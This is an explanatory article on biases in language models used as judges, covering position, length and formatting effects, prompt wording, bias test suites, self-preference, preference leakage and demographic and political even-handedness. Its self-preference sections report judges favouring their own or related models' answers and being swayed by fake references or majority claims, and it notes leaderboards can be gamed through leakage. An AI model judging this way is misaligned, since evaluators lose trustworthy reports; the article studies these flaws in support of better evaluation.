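| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

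The swap helped every judge a little on MT-Bench, where people had called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie, and hurt every judge on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench, it raised the number of ties from 17 to 51, corrected 31 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong. Much of that gain probably comes from adding ties, which the judge seldom declares by itself.

Declaring more ties does not necessarily improve a judge's agreement with humans. Under the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 declared 98 ties, almost exactly the human number, but had the lowest agreement of the five judges, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. When asked to reason step by step, it declared only 14 ties, and its agreement rose by 7 points.

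Soumik's main result is that the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the combined method, beat the frontier judges at about a fifteenth of the cost of the best one. But it led Claude and Llama by only 1.5 points, and each judge's score is uncertain by about 5 points, so the data don't show that it was better than those two. The safest practice is to run both orders, keep both verdicts and publish the flip rate. The tie rule then makes sense if real ties are common. Otherwise, it makes sense to have a person or a stronger judge take a second look.

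### Two studies of length that seem to disagree

Studies by Norman and colleagues and by Soumik also measured whether judges prefer longer answers, and their results appear to conflict. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges. They advise evaluators to stop giving length bias a prominent place when checking judges with standard pairwise prompts. Soumik had a model write an answer and then a longer version that added words but no facts. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. If the judge never declared a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean it chose the longer text 72% of the time and the shorter one 28%. He measured the effect of formatting the same way, using identical content in plain prose and in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings,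 bullet points and bold type.

All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21, so a difference in models doesn't explain the conflict:

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Longer text preferred (Soumik) | Markdown preferred (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
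| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two length columns measure different things. The correlation uses answers from different models, and those answers differ in accuracy, tone and completeness as well as length. If one answer is plainly better, a few extra sentences in the other seldom decide the verdict. The correlation also averages over all pairs, so it can be near zero if length helps an answer on some questions and hurts it on others. Soumik's pairs differ in almost nothing but length, and the right verdict is always a tie, so his test measures how length affects a judge's verdict when quality is about equal.

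Norman and colleagues' correlations are surprisingly low, given that length and other surface features predict about two thirds of the human votes on MT-Bench and these judges usually agree with those votes. They showed every pair in both orders, and it is unclear from their definition whether the calculation reversed the length difference along with the answers. If it didn't, the two orders would have cancelled each other out. Soumik's scores rest on 50 pairs, so each has a sampling error of up to 0.14. The effects for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clear, but those for GPT-4o and Claude can't be distinguished from zero. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" text was also shorter than the original, so the longer text was not the padded one.

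Other tests fall between these two designs because they pad the worse answer. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless string of text to answers in LLMBar and measured an effect of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs so that the worse answer was wordier. This overturned 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 30.5% of those by o4-mini, a reasoning model.

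The results suggest that length affects verdicts little when one answer is clearly better, but a good deal when the two are close in quality. Most pairs are close when a developer compares two versions of the same model or trains a model on comparisons between its own answers. Checking for length effects is still worthwhile in these cases, despite the near-zero correlation on MT-Bench.

Whether a longer answer wins also depends on its content. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, his five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

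### Formatting

The preference for Markdown was larger than the preference for length in four of the five judges. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, so position can't explain it. Formatting may make an answer easier to read, in which case it is reasonable for a judge to reward it. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. With only 60 human verdicts, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, so the excess is clear for the judges at the top of their range but less clear for the one at the bottom.

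The judges' preference for Markdown depended heavily on the subject of the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred Markdown in every mathematics pair, but their scores in creative writing were only +0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Headings and lists help readers follow a calculation, so part of the preference in mathematics may be reasonable. These tests date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

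The simplest remedy is to convert all answers to the same format before judging, unless formatting is part of what the user asked for. Step-by-step reasoning also helped, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

The combined method, which gave the best agreement with people on MT-Bench, mostly did not reduce these biases. Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Llama's preference for longer text rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and GPT-4o's went from neutral to 0.28. A method can therefore bring a judge closer to human votes while making it favor longer answers more, which is less surprising if people also tend to vote for longer answers.

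### Correcting for length after judging

Evaluators can also leave the judge unchanged, estimate how much length contributed to its verdicts, and subtract that. The best-known attempt is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts the results of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Before this correction, telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

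Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. The probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

P = σ( θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub> + φ<sub>m,b</sub> · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) γ<sub>x</sub> ),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation, while φ<sub>m,b</sub> measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this pair of models. The tanh function flattens out, so that going from long to very long adds little. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

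After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average over all instructions:

win rate = 100 · E<sub>x</sub>[ σ( θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub> + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) γ<sub>x</sub> ) ].

Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76 and σ(0.76) is 0.68, the model with longer answers wins 68% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

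On the real leaderboard, the correction shrank the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models the evidence was modest (p = 0.07). Commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers, moved up.

The main objection to the regression is that longer answers are sometimes better. If a model writes more because it explains its reasoning or covers a case that others forget, the regression attributes part of that merit to length and removes it. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* acknowledges that a similar correction for human votes has this problem, because an explained solution to a reasoning problem is both longer and better, and an analysis of existing votes can't separate the two.

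*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared an LLM judge's win rates with human ones on AlpacaEval questions that GPT-4 had answered in different ways. For answers that aimed at higher quality, the win rate was 66.7% with human raters, 70.2% with the judge, and 49.4% with the judge after adjusting for length. For concise answers, the figures were 10.8%, 16.0% and 35.2%. In both cases the adjustment moved the result away from human opinion. The paper instead proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which brought the judge to within about one point of the human win rates. This method requires good reference answers of several lengths.

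The regression also needs answers of varied length from each model. If a model always writes long answers, the data can't show how it would do with short ones, and the corrected score is a guess. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The correction doesn't remove all sensitivity to length either. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to aim for changed. It is best to publish the raw and corrected figures side by side. A large gap between them shows that length matters for that model, and someone can then read the answers to judge whether the extra words are useful.

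### The wording of the prompt

The operator's wording also affects the verdict, as Yagubyan's two equivalent prompts showed. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey describes a wider range of such tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In pairwise comparisons, eight models from 2025 and earlier chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Changing the labels, for instance to "(A)" and "(B)", could move this preference by 5 to 10 points. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it.

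Padolsey then added an instruction to avoid position bias. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", it increased the judges' preference for the second answer by more than 5 points. Its effects differed with other labels, and in one set-up that had been fairly balanced, the judge then chose the first answer only 26.6% of the time. Operators therefore have to test such an instruction with swapped answers, like any other prompt change, because including it doesn't show that the judging is fair.

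Pointwise scores also depend on how the prompt is written. An item's average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity was the last criterion on the list than when it came earlier. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when asked only about clarity, but 4 out of 5 when scoring several qualities at once. When asked how sexist a text was, judges gave it an average of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a letter scale where A meant very sexist. Padolsey suspects that models have learned from star ratings that high numbers mean something good, and so are less likely to give a high number for a fault.

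Stronger judges seem to be less sensitive to prompt wording. When Yang and colleagues varied the prompt on LLMBar, the verdicts of their better judges changed less, and the ranking across model families stayed the same. But Soumik found that adding a five-point rubric lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%, while it changed no judge's agreement on MT-Bench by more than 2.2 points. An operator who tests a prompt only on easy material could miss such a loss. Running two or three rewordings on a sample and reporting how many verdicts change takes little effort.

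### Testing twelve biases at once

Two test suites extend the method of controlled changes to twelve suspected biases each, including some covered later, such as self-preference. Ye and colleagues built the first, CALM. For example, they add an invented book reference to an answer, give it an emotional tone, or tell the judge that 90% of people prefer one of the two answers. They then count how often the verdict stays the same, and compare this with how often it stays the same when they change nothing.

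Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict on 91.5% of pairs when nothing was changed, 86.5% when one answer carried a fake reference, and only 61.0% when the prompt included a claim about which answer the majority preferred. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.5%, 78.7% and 79.1%. On factual questions, an emotional tone changed 30% to 35% of verdicts for five of the six judges, usually against the emotional answer. Padding changed at most 12% of verdicts.

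CALM has a good control for noise but doesn't check whether the new verdict is right, so a judge loses marks even if the edit leads it to the better answer. JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, uses pairs with human labels instead. For most of the biases, a model rewrites the pair so that the worse answer gains the tempting feature and the better one loses it, and a second model checks that the better answer is still better. The score is the bias sensitivity rate:

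BSR = (verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before the change).

Across the twelve biases, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for judging. Length, answer order and attractive formatting were the most persistent problems. Judges that did equally well on the unedited pairs could have rates that differed by a factor of two.

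The rate also has a weakness, because it counts only verdicts that change from correct to incorrect. If a judge's verdicts on close pairs vary at random, some will change in the other direction, and the rate leaves those out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, a net loss of 2 points over 4,504 pairs. GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 and gained 118, which random variation can't explain. A better test would use labeled pairs, as JudgeBiasBench does, and run the judge again on unchanged pairs, as CALM does.

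Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the biases through training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, many pairs of answers in which the worse one had one of the tempting features, and rewarded it for choosing the better one. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these pairs lowered the rate to 20.7%, so the pairs account for more than half of the improvement.

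After training, the misleading features helped the judge, which calls for caution. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 77.4% on the edited pairs, but only from 71.8% to 72.1% on the unedited ones. In most of the edited pairs, the feature is in the worse answer or favours it, so a judge that had learned to distrust all references, confident language or neat formatting would show the same pattern. Such a judge would treat good answers with those features unfairly. Testing for this would require adding the same features to the better answers and counting how often the trained judge rejects them.

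## Judges that favour their own and related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. It is harder to measure than position bias, which an experimenter can test by swapping the order of two answers. Changing which model writes an answer also changes the answer itself, and a strong model may rate its own answers highly simply because they are good.

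A judge that picks its own answers more often than a rival's may not be biased, because its answers may be better. Suppose model J and a rival each answer 100 questions, and J then judges the pairs without seeing who wrote which answer. J picks its own answer 70 times, about 20 more than a fair judge would if the answers were equally good. If independent experts read the same pairs and also prefer J's answer in 70 of them, the quality of J's answers explains its win rate, and the 20 extra picks are not evidence of bias.

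Errors can still cancel out in the total. If J picked its own answer in 61 of the 70 pairs it deserved to win and in 9 of the 30 it deserved to lose, its total would be the correct 70 despite 18 wrong verdicts. Researchers disagree about whether undeserved wins like these 9 are favouritism or just poor judging.

In real data, too, the judge that most often prefers its own answers is not necessarily the most biased. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. But the other judges also put Claude's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom, so the researchers compared the rank each judge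 gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Claude ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the others did, and Qwen 0.32 places higher. The largest gap was 2.94 places, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

### Separating bias from quality

The experts in the example supply what *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls gold judgements, which are verdicts from uninvolved raters that stand in for the answers' real quality. The paper used three language models from outside the tested group as raters and took their majority verdict. This is cheap, but such raters have preferences of their own. If all three prefer detailed answers, a judge that writes and prefers brief ones will look biased towards itself.

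Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human marks and a regression instead. In their model, the mark that judge j gives an answer is

mark = α + δ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub>S + γ<sub>j</sub>·[own answer] + λ<sub>F</sub>·[answer from the same family] + η<sub>d</sub> + ε.

S is the average human mark for that answer, δ<sub>j</sub> is the judge's general leniency, and β<sub>j</sub> shows how closely the judge follows the human marks. η<sub>d</sub> allows for differences between criteria such as completeness and conciseness. After accounting for these, γ<sub>j</sub> is the bonus for the judge's own answers, and λ<sub>F</sub> is the bonus for answers from other models in its family, usually those from the same developer.

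The researchers fitted this to 5,364 answers by nine models, with each answer marked by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. The bonuses were small, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only 0.02 apart, so a bonus of that size could reverse their order.

The regression assumes that, apart from self-preference, the judge and the human raters have the same preferences. If the judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long ones, γ<sub>j</sub> will include that preference. The human marks are also noisy. Agreement between the three raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.28, although all three gave the same mark 81% of the time. When S measures quality imprecisely, some of a strong model's real advantage stays uncorrected and can look like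 self-preference.

Ansari and colleagues use the other judges as the reference instead of human marks, but those judges also favour their own answers. Whenever GPT-5.6 Terra moves its own answer above Claude's, Claude's answer drops a place, so part of Claude's 0.97 comes from the other judges' bias. Physicians had not finished a blinded review, which would settle how good the answers are, when the study appeared.

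In mathematics and programming, a program can check which answer is correct. This removes most of the doubt about quality, but it doesn't explain why a judge picked its own wrong answer.

### Favouritism or guesswork?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. They also reported that the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Other researchers took this as a sign that models might be aware, while judging, that they wrote a text.

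Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a simpler explanation for much of the effect. A judge can give itself an undeserved win only on questions where its own answer was the worse one. These tend to be questions the judge finds hard, and a model that couldn't produce a good answer may also fail to recognise one. If it guesses, it will pick its own worse answer about half the time without favouring itself.

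To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same reference answer, and asked the judge again. Self-preference is then the difference

Δ = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer).

In the example, J chose its own answer in 9 of the 30 pairs where that answer was worse. If it also chooses other models' inferior answers 9 times in 30, Δ is zero and J is a mediocre judge but does not favour itself. If it chooses them only 3 times in 30, Δ is 20 percentage points.

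The researchers applied the test to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs in all. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 49.8%, compared with 50.0% for other models' inferior answers. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The effect reversed on news summaries, the material of the 2024 study, where GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's.

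The 89.6% is an average over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. In about a third of them, Δ was negative, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Counting those as 100% still gives an average of 85%, so the main result holds overall. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, seven of 11 judges kept a significant bias, and Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias.

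One objection to the control is that two answers can both lose to the reference while one is much worse than the other. The researchers repeated the analysis using only other models' answers with the same mistake, and then only answers from models of similar ability. The results were consistent but noisier. The study is also limited by its choice of judges, most of which were open models from 2024.

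### Evidence that the bias persists

A rubric with checkable items leaves a judge little room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether it also leaves no room for self-preference. Twelve models wrote and judged answers to 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" (the IFEval benchmark) and to 177 programming problems (LiveCodeBench), with each software test serving as a rubric item. For items that an answer had failed, the researchers computed

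ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. The programming problems gave stronger evidence, with eight judges' ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 had one of 20.

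That last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because dividing one small rate by a smaller one can give a large number. GPT-5's verdicts were correct for 97% of the items, so it rarely passed any model's failed code. Its few mistakes were still heavily concentrated on its own code. Errors by a model that codes well may be harder to spot, so the researchers also grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty probably explains much of its apparent bias.

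Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more subjective rubrics. After adjusting for general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while the two Llama judges showed no self-preference. On rubric items that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 as judge passed its own responses 1.46 times as often as Claude's. This comparison is close to Roytburg's control, but the evidence is weaker than for code because a majority vote of five models decided what counted as a failure. Items that penalise a fault, and items about communication or emergency referrals, were especially prone to self-preference.

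Another April 2026 study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues), reports that some models favour their own answers and others favour those of other models. The researchers had two outside models mark answers by 20 models, and kept pairs of answers whose marks differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted its baseline rate of choosing a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

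The baseline in that study falls short of what the researchers intended because it measures how often a judge firmly prefers an average answer, but not how much other judges like that judge's own answers. If most models prefer LongCat's style, LongCat will score above the baseline even if it doesn't favour its own answers. The 20 scores average only +0.02, as one would expect if the measure mainly separated popular styles from unpopular ones. Having other judges rule on the same pairs would test this.

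Ansari and colleagues had eight models from 2026 judge the same answers, and all eight favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average. The bias hardly changed (1.26 places) when they removed the rubric on a sample of 100 questions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that judge images as well as text. So although guesswork explains much of the self-preference in older studies, some strong judges do favour their own answers. The size of the effect varies so much that operators have to measure it for the judge they use.

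### When the competitor is human

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This is consistent with self-preference but doesn't establish it. None of the models met Epoch's standard on these tasks, so they may have been unable to recognise the better work, as Roytburg and colleagues would predict.

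Judges may also favour machine-written text in general. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured this separately from self-preference and found that two Llama judges had a strong bias against human summaries. After further training on human-written data, the smaller judge chose human and machine summaries almost equally often. To distinguish this bias from self-preference, one could replace the judge's own text with equally good text from another model. If the judge still preferred it to the human's text, self-preference wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

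### Why a judge might favour itself

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models which answers they had written. On the programming problems, the self-preference ratio for a judge's own answers was 1.88 when it identified them as its own and 0.72 when it did not. This fits the 2024 theory that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, but the cause could run the other way, since a judge may identify an answer as its own because it finds nothing wrong with it.

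In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the authorship labels shown to judges. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the sets carried no trace of a model's writing style. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher marks. But after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

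The researchers then labelled sets as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, often falsely. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made the selection. Telling a judge that work is its own can therefore change its verdict.

When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the real names of the models, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The difference may be because a product name, unlike "your own selection", doesn't tell a model that the answer is its own. Most of the bias in the medical study was present without names, so hiding them is not an adequate safeguard.

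*Familiarity.* Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a model's own text usually scores low. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in 2024 that judges simply reward familiar, low-perplexity text. If so, the bias should disappear when a judge's own answers and other models' answers are equally familiar. Pombal and colleagues compared answers in the lowest quarter of perplexity and still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on the programming problems. The ratio on HealthBench was 1.03, but the nine judges in this test showed almost no self-preference on that benchmark on average to begin with. Chae and colleagues also count their unlabelled result as evidence against this explanation, but their test is weak because it used ready-made sentences that no model had worded.

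Related models may learn similar habits from shared training and make similar mistakes. GPT-5 marked failed software tests as passed about 12 times as often when GPT-oss-120B wrote the code as when unrelated models did. Self-recognition can't explain this unless GPT-5 mistook its relative's code for its own. Ansari and colleagues also found a family effect of 1.27 places, but their calculation includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for related models alone.

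### Preference leakage

Two models can be related without coming from the same developer. Developers often train a new model on answers generated by an existing one, and the new model picks up some of the older model's habits. If the older model then judges the new one, it may reward those habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) named this problem after the better-known leakage of test questions into training data.

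In the experiments, each judge clearly favoured its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain types of question, and it was hardest to detect where the criteria were subjective. A developer could therefore climb a leaderboard by training a model on the judge's answers, even if the model were no better for its users.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested a chatbot that coaches people in dental hygiene and found no bias by Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards models trained on Claude's text. The small test used two student models, trained on amounts of Claude-generated examples ranging from 1,000 to the full set. A bias should have raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's marks relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the number of examples grew, but no measure showed this in both students. However, the smallest training set already had 1,000 examples, so the test would have missed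 a bias that was fully formed by then.

Leakage is hard to rule out because developers don't always disclose where their training data came from. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, and that it is still an open question how to measure this.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a family that has no model in the comparison. This prevents self-preference and family preference, but not leakage. When every available judge belongs to a competitor, operators can use several judges and exclude each from marking its own family. This skews the scores if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose three judges give every answer 6, 7 and 8 points. A model related to the strictest judge gets an average of 7.5 from the other two, while a model related to the most lenient gets 6.5. Subtracting each judge's average mark from its marks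 before combining them removes this difference.

Rewriting all the answers in a common style is meant to remove cues a judge might use to recognise its own text. Mahbub and Feng tested synonym replacement and paraphrasing on reading-comprehension answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to that set-up, two of the three judges showed no self-preference. For the third, Llama 4 Scout, self-preference fell from 35.3% to 6.5%. Paraphrasing may still help judges with a real bias, but a drop in self-preference measured without the control doesn't show that it does. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors or remove something the user asked for, and if one model rewrites everything, all the answers acquire that model's style, which related judges may favour.

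Researchers with access to a model's weights can also use activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations while it judges, to suppress a particular behaviour. *Breaking the Mirror* proposed this for self-preference in 2025. The method depends on clean examples of the behaviour. Roytburg and colleagues warn that uncontrolled examples consist largely of guesses, so an intervention based on them may target uncertainty rather than self-preference. Operators who use a commercial judge through its provider usually can't alter its activations.

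Changing the prompt to reduce self-preference has had mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take a majority vote. This reduced their measure of self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. One model improved by 69.9%, so the other three improved by less than a fifth on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave inconsistent results in the tests by Roytburg and colleagues and increased self-preference in some Qwen models. More reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval.

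Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated bonuses from the judge's marks. This requires human marks for a sample of similar answers, and new estimates whenever the judge or the task changes. Panels that mix model families reduce the bias without human marks, but don't remove it. On the programming problems, a majority vote of five judges lowered the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20 to 4.2.

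## Even treatment of viewpoints, groups and languages

A judge unrelated to the models it grades can still favour one political side, one group of people or one language. The usual check is a paired test, in which the judge grades two items that differ in only one respect, such as the side an essay argues for, the author's ethnicity, the dialect or the language.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, showed six judges pairs of texts with invented labels, for instance that an educated person wrote the first and an uneducated person the second. They then swapped the labels and left the texts alone. Their measure is

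shift = P(first text wins | first labelled "educated") − P(first text wins | first labelled "uneducated").

Changing the labels on creative writing shifted Qwen3-235B's verdicts by 74 points, equivalent to picking the first story in 87 of 100 pairs under one labelling and in 13 under the other. The shift was 65 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 8 for GPT-4o. Age labels also moved Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts 29 points towards stories by supposedly older authors. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points, and neither gender nor ethnicity labels had a consistent effect across judges.

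The small shifts for gender and ethnicity are weaker evidence of neutrality than they look, because each test used only 100 pairs and opposite shifts cancel out in the measure, as they do in position bias. An explicit label is also only one way to reveal who someone is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, explicit labels and earlier dialogue as signals of a person's race or gender. It examined models' general responses, not their verdicts as judges. A test with a single type of signal contradicted the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, and dialect was the most frequent outlier for race. An operator can delete authors' names and biographies before judging, but dialect stays in the text, so it needs its own paired test.

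### Whose standards the judge applies

A judge could ignore every label and still grade by the standards of one group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with people who rated how polite, intimate or offensive texts were on a five-point scale. The study compared whole distributions of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men gave one Reddit comment two 2s and two 3s for offensiveness, while four women gave it two 1s, a 3 and a 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men found the comment mildly offensive and the women were split.

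The similarity between a judge and a group is

s = 1 − (|P<sub>1</sub> − Q<sub>1</sub>| + |P<sub>2</sub> − Q<sub>2</sub>| + |P<sub>3</sub> − Q<sub>3</sub>| + |P<sub>4</sub> − Q<sub>4</sub>|) / 4,

where P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the judge gives a rating of k or lower, and Q<sub>k</sub> is the share of the group that does. Identical distributions score 1. The men and women in the example score 0.75 against each other.

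When given no instruction about perspective, the judges matched White and college-educated raters best. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as judges, similarity averaged 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters, which corresponds to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. The judges matched men and women equally well.

Telling the judges to answer as a member of the group in question made them match Black raters less well, with similarity on offensiveness falling by 0.074. Black raters had found the texts more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the instruction raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. It also raised the judges' ratings by 0.039 when they answered as women, although women's own ratings were almost exactly average. The judges apparently applied a stereotype of who takes offence. The study used only English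 texts and open models of at most 70 billion parameters. Larger commercial judges may behave differently, although size made no difference to this effect within the study.

### Grading political even-handedness

AI developers use LLM judges to test whether their own models treat political sides alike. The best-documented test is Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in US politics. The prompts in each pair ask for help with opposing positions, such as arguing for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. The tested model answers both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the first response is better, the second is better, or both are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96%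 for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Claude was therefore grading Claude, but self-preference matters less here than in an ordinary comparison. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so any bias toward that model's style should largely cancel out. A political slant doesn't cancel out, because a grader that favors progressive arguments will rate some equal pairs as unequal and others as equal when the conservative essay is stronger.

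To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had two other models grade a sample built on 250 prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%, and Anthropic concluded that the models were more consistent than people. Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, also give Cohen's kappa, which was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Opus. The kappas are lower than the agreement rates because most pairs are even-handed, so graders often agree by chance. If two graders each call 90 of 100 pairs even-handed, they agree on 82 by chance, and agreement on 92 gives a kappa of 0.56. In that case each grader flags ten pairs as uneven, but they flag only six of the same pairs.

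The two companies' graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4's responses. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even when one response only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, or when one side got a clearly better argument. Claude rated both kinds of pair as uneven. The graders had the same instructions but apparently weighted parts of them differently.

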